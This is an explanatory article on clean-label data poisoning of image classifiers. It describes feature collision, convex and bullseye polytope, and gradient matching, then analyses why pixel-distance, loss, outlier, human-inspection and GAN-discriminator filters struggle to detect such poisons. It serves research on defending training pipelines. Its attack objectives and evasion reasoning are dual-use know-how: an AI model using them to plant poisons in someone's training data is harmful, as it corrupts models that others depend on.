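# Why clean-label poisons look normal to loss and outlier filters

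## Clean-label poisoning and the filters meant to catch it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier, for example, learns from a training set of pictures with labels such as "otter" or "labrador", and someone who can alter part of that set can change what the model does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as any adversarial attack during the training stage, and dates the first known example to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives a more everyday example, in which a company floods people with spam that mentions a competitor's name, their spam filters learn to treat the name as a sign of spam, and the competitor's real emails land in the junk folder.

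Attackers can poison training data because few developers make all of it themselves. Developers also scrape data from the web, gather it from users or download it from outside vendors. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker can leave doctored images online and wait for a data-collection bot to pick them up.

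Some poisoners try to lower a model's accuracy across the board, which the developer notices as soon as she tests the model. A targeted attack is harder to notice because the attacker wants one wrong answer on one chosen input and no change elsewhere. A backdoor attack is similar, but the attacker must also add a trigger, such as a sticker, to the test image. Across 1,099 targeted attacks, each on a different test image, Shafahi and colleagues saw overall test accuracy fall from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points, and by 0.4 at worst. Drops that small would not have alerted a developer, so she has to look for poisons in the training set itself.

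### One otter, many labradors

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In one example, the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photo of an otter as a labrador retriever.

The crude way to do this is to add the otter photo itself to the training set with the label "labrador". Deep networks have enough capacity to fit almost any example, even a mislabelled one, so the model memorises the false label and later predicts it for that photo. But the attacker must control the labels, and anyone who looks through the labrador images can spot the otter. If a person or an outside service assigns the labels, they will mark the photo "otter" and the attack fails. According to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the harder setting, where the attacker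 has no control over labels, because the mislabelling attack is so easy.

In that setting the otter never enters the training set. The attacker slightly changes the pixel values in photos of labradors and submits them as training data, and a human labeller correctly labels them "labrador". A model trained on these photos and the untouched ones then misclassifies the otter. Geiping and colleagues achieved this by altering 0.1% of the training images, or just over a thousand photos on ImageNet, and changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

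The altered labrador photos are poisons, which are training examples that an attacker has changed to alter the trained model's behavior. They are clean-label poisons because each one carries the label a human would give it. The original labrador photo behind each poison is its base image, and the otter photo is the target. The attacker never modifies the target, so the attack can be used against, for example, a camera that someone else controls. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and it is 8 in the otter example. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, which is 0.1% here.

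Two common methods in this literature make altered labrador images affect how a model classifies an otter. Feature collision gives each poison an internal representation close to the target otter's. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that training on them moves the model's weights in the direction that an otter mislabelled as a labrador would.

### What the attacker knows, and how the victim trains

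Geiping and colleagues illustrate their threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and know, with a scanner that classifies luggage images. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can modify a small part of the training data. The modified images pass a person's cursory inspection of the whole set and receive their correct labels. The system then performs normally in validation and fails only on that bag.

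In the formal version, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim model, the model trained on the poisoned data. The attacker does not know its random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the random crops and flips applied to the images. The budget is usually below 1% and ε at most 16. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the target receives the attacker's label.

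In transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, the activations of the network's penultimate layer (2,048 of them in the network that Shafahi and colleagues used). These numbers are the image's coordinates in feature space. Because the frozen part never changes, an attacker with a copy of the same public network can compute in advance where the target and every poison will sit in that space.

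In from-scratch training, all the weights start at random and all of them change, so the poisons help shape the features that determine their own positions in feature space. This makes the attack much harder. In transfer learning, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison per target. When they let every layer train, they needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to succeed around 60% of the time. Even then, their network started from pretrained weights, which makes the attack easier than starting from random ones. The difference between the two settings also matters to the defender, because any measurement in feature space depends on the network used, and that network may or may not have trained on the poisons.

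### A score and a threshold

A filter scores how anomalous each training point is and removes the points that score beyond a cut-off. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the score as a function s(x, y) of an example x and its label y. The defender trains only on the pairs that score below a threshold τ for their class.

The filters differ almost entirely in how they score each point. Koh and colleagues compared five scores, including a point's distance to the average of its class, its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and its loss, which training tries to minimise and which measures how badly a model fits the point. The model a filter uses to compute its scores is called the reference model. To compute loss, the defender first trained this model on the complete, unfiltered data, including the poisons, so the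 reference model was itself poisoned. In these experiments, the filters discarded 5% of each class, and the attackers added at most 3% poisoned data.

A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisons it removes, its false positive rate is the share of clean points it removes, and its precision is the share of removed points that are poisons. The counts below are invented and assume a training set of 50,000 images with a poison budget of 1%.

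| | Filter A | Filter B (removes 5% of images at random) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons in the training set | 500 | 500 |
| Clean images in the training set | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Poisons removed | 400 | 25 |
| Clean images removed | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 13.9% | 1% |

Filter B's score is useless. On average, its true and false positive rates are equal at any threshold, and its precision equals the poison budget. Filter A's score carries real information, but the filter still removes about six clean images for each poison and leaves 100 poisons in the data. Those may or may not be enough to make the model classify the otter as a labrador, so the true positive rate alone can't establish whether the attack succeeds without retraining the model and testing it.

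### The assumption that harmful points are unusual points

Koh and colleagues explain why a defender would expect poisons to score high. The defender reasons that poisoned data resembling clean data should have little effect on the learned model. An attacker who wants a larger effect would therefore have to use points that look different, so discarding points that look too different should protect the model. NIST gives the same premise for cleaning training data, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, in its discussion of attacks that degrade a model's accuracy in general.

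The premise had good experimental support for attacks of that sort. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* on linear classifiers, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. He relabels real examples from one class as the other, then repeatedly adjusts their feature values in the direction that most increases the retrained classifier's error on held-out data. The only restriction is that each value must stay within its legal range.

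With a linear model, the loss on a point can grow without limit as the point moves outward, so this procedure pushes poisons outward. In a two-dimensional demonstration, Paudice and colleagues drew 25 points for each of two classes and let the attacker add one poison anywhere inside a box. The poison ended up on the border of the box, well away from the genuine points with the same label, and noticeably shifted the decision boundary.

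The outlier filter starts from data the defender trusts. It splits the trusted points by class and gives each one an outlier score, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted neighbour. It sets a threshold for each class at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, the defender expects to discard about 1% of the genuine points. The filter accepts a new point only if it scores below the threshold for its class.

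On Spambase, a set of emails that Paudice and colleagues reduced to 54 yes-or-no word features, the unfiltered classifier's test error rose from 0.112 to 0.195 as the attacker added poisons amounting to 20% of the training set. With the nearest-neighbour filter, the error was 0.114 at every poisoning level from zero to 20%, which means the filter was catching essentially all of the poisons. A harder test used handwritten digits, 1s against 7s, with 784 pixel features and 800 training images. The unfiltered error rose from 0.037 to 0.391, and the filter held it to about 0.07, nearly double its clean value. One density-based score was the best of the group on the emails but the worst on the digits, and Paudice and colleagues suspect that estimating density is too hard in 784 dimensions.

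In the same experiments, flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails without changing their contents did less damage than the optimised attack to an unfiltered classifier, but more once a filter was in place. At 20% poisoning, label flipping produced an error of 0.180 without a filter and 0.149 with one, while a filter of the same design reduced the error from the optimised attack to 0.116. The flipped points are real emails, and on average they lie closer than the optimised points to the genuine points of the class whose label they carry. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability that had been ignored in earlier attacks.

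The filter had as many trusted examples as training examples, 200 of each for emails and 800 of each for digits. Koh and colleagues observe that a defender who can collect a lot of trusted data could train on that alone and have no poisoning problem. They leave open whether a small trusted set would do as well, and these experiments don't settle it.

The 2018 result is sound for the attacks it covers, in which attackers try to raise a linear model's overall error, choose their own labels and make no attempt to stay inconspicuous. The otter attack differs on all of these points. The defender's reasoning relies on the fact that raising the error on a whole test set takes a substantial change to the model. Changing the answer for one photo takes a much smaller change, and if that is spread over a thousand labrador photos, each may need to contribute very little.

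### Looking right to a person and looking ordinary to a statistic

People who say a clean-label poison looks normal often conflate two claims. One is that a person would accept the image and its label, and the other is that some statistic computed on the point falls in the usual range. Koh and colleagues separate the two, noting that clean-label points "can fool human experts but still look like statistical outliers". They designed their own poisons to stay under the thresholds of automatic filters, but a human reader might well reject them, since a poisoned email in their format is a list of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

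There is less evidence that people see clean-label poisons as correctly labelled than the name suggests. Geiping and colleagues assume that the bound on ε keeps the labels correct, which is reasonable at ε = 8, but they don't test this with labellers. Shafahi and colleagues judged by eye that an overlay of the target at 30% opacity was often hard to recognise on small images, and that one at 50% was noticeable. They add that an auditor who doesn't know the target and doesn't see all the poisons side by side is unlikely to flag them.

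Whether a poisoned image is statistically ordinary depends on the score used to judge it, and on the reference model if the score needs one. Suppose an attacker alters a labrador photo by feature collision. A filter that measures pixel distance from other labradors gives it almost the same score as the unaltered photo. A filter that measures distance in the feature space of a clean network places it among the otters, even though its labrador label is correct.

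## How feature collision and gradient matching build their points

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker's goal in the otter example as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose the poisons' pixel values so that the trained model has the lowest possible loss on the otter photo when "labrador" counts as the right answer. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the whole training set, poisons included. This is very hard to compute because any change to a poison's pixels changes the trained weights, so to know which changes help, the attacker would have to trace each one through the entire training run.

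Nobody can solve this nested problem exactly for a deep network. Huang and colleagues approximated it by simulating two more training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks and adjusting the poisons to lower the target's loss under the attacker's label after those steps. Their attack was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs (full passes through the data) of normal training. Feature collision and gradient matching take far less computation because each replaces the nested problem with a simpler one that can be solved using a single trained network. The choice of simpler problem also determines which properties of a poison the attacker controls.

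### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues published feature collision in 2018. Let f(x) be the penultimate-layer activations that a network computes for an image x, let t be the target, and let b be the base image. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where the double bars measure straight-line distance. The feature term, ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², is small when the poison sits next to the otter in feature space. The pixel term, ‖x − b‖², is small when the poison still looks like the original labrador photo. The constant β sets how much the pixel term counts. Features depend on pixels in such a complicated way that an attacker can find images for which both terms are small.

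The label stays correct because a human labeller sees only the pixels. If the pixel term has kept the image looking like a labrador, the labeller correctly writes "labrador". A clean network, which relies on the features, would classify the same image as an otter.

In transfer learning, the victim freezes f and fits a new last layer, which draws flat boundaries through feature space. The poison is labeled labrador but lies among the otters, so training rotates the boundary until the poison is on the labrador side. The otter photo right beside it tends to cross over as well. That photo isn't in the training set, so misclassifying it doesn't increase the training loss.

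Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 single-poison attacks on a network trained to classify dogs and fish from 900 images of each. Every attack succeeded, and the poisoned models misclassified their targets with a median confidence of 99.6%. Retraining rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. An earlier clean-label attack on the same task had succeeded in 57% of trials.

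The task favoured the attacker because the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including one in a very unusual position in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The feature-collision search could stop once the poison came within 3 units of its target in feature space, a threshold chosen because it was the smallest distance between any two training images. A finished poison could therefore be closer to its target than any two training images were to each other, even though the poison and target showed different animals.

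The pixel term discourages visible changes but doesn't limit them. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created several published attacks and found that some supposedly "clean-label" images were not clean-label. Feature collision with the pixel penalty made one cat photo unrecognisable. The remedy is to drop the pixel term and cap the change to each pixel value at ε. Shafahi and colleagues had already tried this version on their dog and fish task with ε = 2, and the attack still succeeded every time.

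Feature collision is much weaker when the victim trains every layer. A single poison failed in that setting, because retraining changes the early layers and moves the poison back among images of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues got around this with the 50 overlaid poisons mentioned earlier, which they made from different base images. The overlay puts some of the target's pixels into every poison, which makes the poisons harder for a network to separate from the target. The attack worked better on targets that were already unusual for their class. Its success rate was 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network classified with the least confidence, against 53% for airplanes picked at random.

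Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, and the attack failed without the overlay. When they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, feature collision succeeded in 0% of trials at every poison budget they tried.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision matches each poison to the target on hundreds or thousands of feature values, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network has to match them on several substitute networks at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, observed that with so many conditions the optimiser tends to make the target visible in the poison. In one example, the target was a fish and the base images were photos of hooks. One poison showed a fish tail and another showed almost a whole fish.

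Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, only requires the poisons' features to surround the target's. They prove that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to one, then every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "labrador" must also label the target "labrador". The region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, so it contains every such average of its points. The attacker chooses both the weights and the pixels to minimise the distance between f(t) and the weighted average, and keeps every pixel change within ε. With five poisons per target, the attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of the victim networks that Zhu and colleagues tried in transfer learning, while feature collision stayed below half on all of them.

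In practice, the convex polytope optimisation stops improving once the target is barely inside the region the poisons surround, where a small difference in the victim's feature space can push it out. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by giving every poison the same weight, so that the target sits at the plain average of the poisons. When victims retrained all layers of a pretrained network, this raised the success rate by 26.75 points on average over convex polytope, and producing the poisons took a twelfth of the time.

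The theorem applies only if the classifier gives every poison its training label, which real victims don't always do. In one set of Aghakhani and colleagues' transfer-learning tests, with five poisons per target, the victims gave only 84% of the poisons their training labels, and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time.

The target's position now depends on the poisons as a group, so two poisons on opposite sides of the otter, each some distance away, can satisfy the objective as well as two right on top of it. A filter that looks for single points next to the otter would detect fewer of these poisons.

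### Gradient matching

Gradient matching starts from the crude attack with the mislabelled otter photo. For each training example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The mislabelled otter photo would contribute its gradient to some of these steps, and over many steps this would teach the network to call that photo a labrador.

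The attacker can't add the mislabelled otter to the training set, but may be able to make correctly labelled labradors that change the weights in the same way. If the poisons' average gradient equalled the mislabelled otter's gradient at every set of weights the network passed through, lowering the loss on the poisons would also lower the loss on the otter labelled as a labrador. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the size of gradients changes so much over training. They match only the gradient's direction, and only at the weights of one clean, fully trained network.

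Write g for the gradient of the mislabelled target and gᵢ for the gradient of poison number i under its own correct label, and let G be the sum of all the gᵢ. The attacker changes the poisons' pixels to minimise

B = 1 − (g · G) / (‖g‖ ‖G‖)

subject to the rule that no pixel moves by more than ε from its base image. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

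Only the sum G appears in the formula, so the attacker gains nothing by making each poison's gradient resemble the otter's. Suppose the otter's gradient is (1, 0) and three poisons have gradients (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, −0.4) and (0.1, −0.1). The poisons' gradients add up to (0.6, 0), which points the same way as the otter's, so B is 0. But each poison's own gradient is between 45 and 68 degrees away from the otter's. The cosine also ignores length, so the objective doesn't favour poisons with large gradients over those with small ones.

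Gradient matching has no pixel term like the one in feature collision, so only the bound ε keeps the image looking like a labrador. Geiping and colleagues note that with a single poison and unlimited changes, minimising B amounts to reconstructing an image from its gradient, and the best possible poison is the otter photo itself, mislabelled as a labrador. The bound forces the attacker to settle for an imperfect match, and a larger ε allows a better one. Within the bound, the objective does not penalise larger pixel changes.

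Aghakhani and colleagues measured how the perturbation bound affects attack success, though they did so for bullseye polytope in transfer learning. The attack succeeded in 4.5% of trials at a bound of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, 33% at about 8, and 42.5% at about 25. Raising the bound to 76 added almost nothing. For that attack, changes small enough to be hard to see achieved most of the success that larger changes did.

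### Why a match at one set of weights might last

Matching gradients at one set of weights doesn't obviously help, because the victim starts from random weights and may never pass near the ones the attacker used. Proposition 1 in Geiping and colleagues' paper addresses when the attack carries through. It adapts a classical result on gradient descent, and it assumes that the loss for classifying the otter as a labrador is reasonably smooth and that the victim's steps are small enough.

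Under those conditions, if the gradient of the victim's training loss is less than 90 degrees away from the gradient of the otter's "labrador" loss, which the attacker wants to lower, then a training step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. If the cosine between the two gradients also stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, training settles at a point where the gradient of the otter's "labrador" loss is zero.

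Geiping and colleagues say the strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned at almost every step, but the attacker has only arranged alignment at one set of weights. The theorem also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, and with a 1% budget, the attacker never touched 99% of the images that produce it. A flat point doesn't guarantee success either, since the loss could level off while the model still calls the photo an otter.

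Measurements help with the first two of these gaps. Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with and without poisons, and tracked the average cosine between the otter-style adversarial gradient and the gradient of each training batch. The average was positive in both networks early in training. It then stayed positive in the poisoned network but became negative in the clean one, where further training worked against the attacker. This is good evidence that the match can carry over to new weights in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it must, so the case for the attack rests on its success rates.

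### How often the attacks work

The original success rates date from 2018 to 2020 and vary greatly with the setting. Most of the tests that train a network from scratch use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For each setting on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and poison class, made one poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight new networks on each dataset. They also used the feature collision and bullseye polytope objectives in their own procedure, so that the attacks differed mainly in their objective.

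Schwarzschild and colleagues built an independent benchmark because earlier attacks had been tested under conditions too different for their results to be compared. It fixes ε at 8, picks targets and base images at random, and runs 100 trials on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. The from-scratch test averages results over three network designs, only one of which the attacker can access. A second test uses TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 250 poisons.

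| From-scratch test | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% budget, ε = 16 | 1.25% | 3.75% | 90% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10, six-layer network, 1% budget, ε = 32 | 52.5% | 78.75% | 86.25% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10, average of three networks, ε = 8 | 1.33% | 2.33% | 26% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, TinyImageNet, ε = 8 | 4% | 44% | 32% |

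The success rates of 90% against 1.25% on ResNet-18 are the clearest evidence that matching gradients works where matching features doesn't. But that test favors gradient matching, because the other two attacks were built for victims who start from a pretrained network. In a shallower network with a looser bound, the feature-based attacks do reasonably well even when the victim trains from scratch. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope came out ahead, but only by three successes in 25 trials.

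Geiping and colleagues also ran their attack on the Schwarzschild benchmark, where it succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the network they had used to make the poisons. The same poisons succeeded 36% of the time on a second network design and 8% on a third, for an average of about 30%, close to the benchmark's own 26%. Success on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 45%, probably in large part because ε was halved from 16 to 8, though the targets also differed.

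On full-size ImageNet, their attack succeeded in 80% of cases with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, against a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes from ten targets, with one model trained for each. They also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's commercial model-training service, whose network design they didn't know. With ε = 32, the service's model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

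Feature collision also became less effective in transfer learning when the benchmark removed some of the favorable conditions of the original tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the network on one dataset and trained the last layer on another, with 25 poisons among 2,500 images. Feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact frozen network and 7% when the attacker did not. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% and 8.5% of the time, respectively. In a separate test, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target photo was flipped left to right.

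*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) re-ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes. Under favourable conditions, the attack was generally effective, but its success rate varied substantially from one plane to the next. This fits the older finding about unusual airplanes, and it means that an average over a handful of targets can easily mislead.

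*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned training data, reports the highest recent success rates for these attacks. Before any cleaning, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95 to 100% of trials and gradient matching in 75 to 100%, in tests on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The rates come in steps of five points, as they would with about 20 trials per setting, so the spread within each range may be partly chance. Even so, both attacks are still strong enough to be a fair test for a filter in 2026.

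### Neither attack is built to evade a filter

The two objectives use only pixels and the features or gradients that the attacker's own network computes. Neither includes a detector or a term for the poison's loss, its distance from the average labrador, the labels of its nearest neighbours or the size of its gradient. An attacker could add such a term, and Koh and colleagues did something similar when they built poisons that stay under a filter's threshold. Geiping and colleagues say they did not try to hide their images beyond limiting the pixel changes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues noted in 2020 that attacks designed to avoid detection were still relatively unexplored.

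The poisons therefore look normal because of two constraints that the attacker accepted for other reasons. The label is correct because the attacker doesn't control labelling, and the image is a real labrador photo with small changes because a human might look at it. Any score that depends mainly on the label and the picture's overall look will be close to the untouched photo's score, without the attacker having to aim for this.

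Scores that depend on a network are a different matter, because each attack fixes some network-based properties and leaves others alone.

| Attack | What the objective fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Each poison's features are close to the target's | Each poison's loss and gradient |
| Convex polytope | Some weighted average of the poisons' features is close to the target's | Where each poison sits, its loss and its gradient |
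| Bullseye polytope | The plain average of the poisons' features is close to the target's | Where each poison sits, its loss and its gradient |
| Gradient matching | The sum of the poisons' gradients points the same way as the mislabelled target's | Each poison's own gradient, its features and its loss |

Because the attack doesn't constrain a poison's loss or features, the pixel changes that align the gradients could also push that loss or those features far from those of other labradors. Only measurement can show whether this happens. Geiping and colleagues made the first such measurement for gradient matching with their own outlier filter, which did barely better than random guessing.

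The attacker arranges the fixed properties on one particular network, so they may not hold on another. A defender who has the same frozen network can find a feature collision, but the collision may no longer exist after the model is trained from scratch.

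## What shows in the pixels

The simplest filters use only the image. They need no reference model, so they work the same way regardless of how the victim trains or which network the defender has. Their only signal is the attacker's change to the base image, and the perturbation bound limits its size.

### How far a poison moves

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. If the values are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to ε = 8 can change each one by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by that much moves the image a straight-line distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. At ε = 16, the maximum is 3.48. Real perturbations usually stay below these limits. If the changes at ε = 8 were spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255, the image would move by only about 1.0.

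Two ordinary photographs are much further apart than that. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a privacy paper, split CIFAR-10 into two parts and found, for each image in one part, the closest image in the other. The average squared difference per pixel value was 0.1284, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, this gives a root-mean-square distance of about 9.9, which is a little higher than the average distance, and pixel values typically differ by about 46 out of 255. The closest image could come from any class, so the closest image with the same label is at least as far away. A poison at ε = 8 moves an image at most 18% of the typical distance to the nearest other photograph, and a poison at ε = 16 moves it at most 35%.

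A defender who had the base image could easily find the poison by searching for near-duplicates. The two images would be less than 2 apart, while even close neighbours in the dataset are usually about 10 apart. But in the usual threat model the poison replaces its base image in the training set, so she has nothing to compare it with unless she finds another copy of the original.

Some feature-collision poisons have no hard bound on how much they change the image. A 30% overlay of the target moves the base image by 30% of the distance between the two photographs. Most pairs of photographs are more than 10 apart, so the overlay usually moves the image by more than 3.0. That is more than ε = 8 allows, even if a person finds the overlay hard to see.

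### Why distances and variances barely change

Consider a filter that scores each image by its distance to the average image of its class. Write x for the base image, μ for the class average and δ for the perturbation. The squared distance from the poison to the average is

‖x + δ − μ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + 2δ · (x − μ) + ‖δ‖²

The middle term is positive if the perturbation δ pushes the image away from the average and negative if it pushes the image towards it. The attacker chooses δ to change features or gradients, which doesn't favor either direction. In 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, so the middle term is usually small.

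Without the middle term, the distance hardly changes. Suppose a dog photo is at distance 10 from the average dog photo. Its distance rises to at most √(100 + 3.02), or 10.15, at ε = 8, and to at most 10.59 at ε = 16. The filter would need to detect an increase of 1.5% or 6% in a quantity that varies a lot between ordinary dog photos. Pushing the image straight outward would raise the distance to 11.74 at ε = 8, but this doesn't help the attack.

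The perturbation also barely changes the variance of the pixel values. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, or a variance of 0.0625. A perturbation uncorrelated with the image adds its own variance, which is at most 0.001 at ε = 8 and 0.004 at ε = 16. This raises the standard deviation to at most 0.252 or 0.258, a much smaller change than the ordinary differences in contrast between photographs. The average brightness changes even less, because increases in some pixel values cancel decreases in others.

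Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran a test that agrees with this arithmetic. They replaced 10% of the dog images in CIFAR-10 with feature-collision poisons and picked out the 100 dog images closest to the class average in pixels. Of these, 90 were clean, which is what a random pick would give on average. The poisons were as common among the most typical dogs as they were in the whole class. This is one test on one class, and with 100 images, chance alone would shift the count by about three, so it can't rule out a weak signal. (They also tried criteria that depend on a trained network, such as its loss.)

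### What human inspectors noticed

Attack papers usually assume that people would accept the poisons, but Zeng and colleagues tested this. They recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and built 16 small datasets from CIFAR-10, each poisoned with a different attack. Each dataset had 1,000 images, including 100 poisons. A different group of three inspectors checked each dataset. They saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

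| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Share of poisons that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. In a dataset of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned by an image-only attack, they would catch fewer than 14 of the poisons and flag about 82 of the clean images. That is close to guessing, since flagging 10% of the images at random would catch about 10 of the poisons. Inspectors did well when the label was wrong, but no better when the attacker had also changed the image, which suggests that they were noticing the wrong label.

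*SAGE* later repeats the 86% figure and says that human checking is unreliable "for precisely the attacks we study". The number matches the original, but the claim is too broad, because only one of the seven attacks in *SAGE*, Narcissus, was in the human study. All five image-only attacks in that study were backdoors: Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and three versions of Narcissus. The inspectors never saw a poison made by feature collision or gradient matching.

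The result probably carries over to bounded poisons on the same images. The basic version of Narcissus changes pixel values by at most 16, which is also the bound in many gradient-matching tests on CIFAR-10. An inspector who passes an image has accepted both the picture and its label, so the study supports the claim that a person would give such poisons the labels they carry. It is much weaker evidence about attacks with ε = 32, or about feature collision with only a pixel penalty, which can make a photo unrecognisable. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only CIFAR-10 and that the effect of image resolution is still unknown. CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry because they are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people may do better or worse on full-size photographs.

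### Detectors that learn what clean images look like

Distance to the average weights every direction of change equally. A trained detector can learn which changes are unusual for real images, so it might detect a small perturbation with an odd pattern.

A defender can build such a detector by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator makes fake images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the defender can discard the generator and use the discriminator as a filter, on the theory that it will score tampered images as less real.

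Smutny (2025) tried this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Smutny trained a separate discriminator for each digit on 1,000 clean images and tested it on 2,000 more images of that digit, half of them perturbed. The discriminators caught every perturbed image once the perturbation reached 0.2 or 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, depending on the digit. That corresponds to ε = 51 or 77, while most of the attacks discussed so far use 8 or 16.

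On MNIST, a perturbation of that size is not subtle. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks* also measured nearest-neighbour distances there, and its figure converts to about 3.7. Changing all 784 pixel values by 0.2 would move a digit by 5.6. So at the size where detection became complete, the perturbation could move an image further than the typical distance to its nearest neighbour.

The results for smaller perturbations depend on the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the discriminators struggled to detect perturbations below 0.1 (about ε = 26). Smutny then moved the threshold to the average score of clean images of the same digit. This caught weaker perturbations, but it would also flag roughly half of the clean images. Smutny reports a steady number of false positives at every perturbation size and recommends the method only as a first check alongside others.

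The study also used a different kind of poison. The tool Smutny cites applies the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction most increases a classifier's loss. It doesn't use a target image, match gradients or make images collide in feature space. The study is evidence about large, crude perturbations of simple images, and a defender can learn little from it about feature collision or gradient matching at ε = 8.

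An earlier GAN-based filter comes closer to the attacks at issue. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender already trusts 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. It uses one GAN to generate more images like the trusted ones, trains a second GAN on the enlarged set, and keeps the second GAN's discriminator as the filter. The discriminator's scores on the enlarged set averaged −0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The threshold is 1.96 standard deviations below that average, at −0.99, so the filter should reject only a small share of clean images.

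The clean-label poisons came from a successor to feature collision, apparently the convex polytope attack. On 12,000 clean and 12,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the threshold used separated the scores of the two groups well. The filter's accuracy averaged more than 0.9 across four kinds of attack, including label flipping and an attack on house-price prediction.

Half of the images in that test were poisons, which makes the filter look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on both poisons and clean images, and an attacker has poisoned 1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It would then remove 450 of the 500 poisons, but also 4,950 clean images. The filter also depends on the large trusted set. *SAGE* reports that its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrinks to 0.5%. Even so, the result shows that poisons related to feature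 collision can differ from clean images in ways that a network learns to detect without training on examples of the attack.

### Looking at fine texture

Fine texture is one likely source of this difference. A frequency transform, such as the Fourier or discrete cosine transform, represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are gradual changes in shade, and the high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Most of the variation in a natural photograph is in the low frequencies, so a small amount of added high-frequency variation can stand out.

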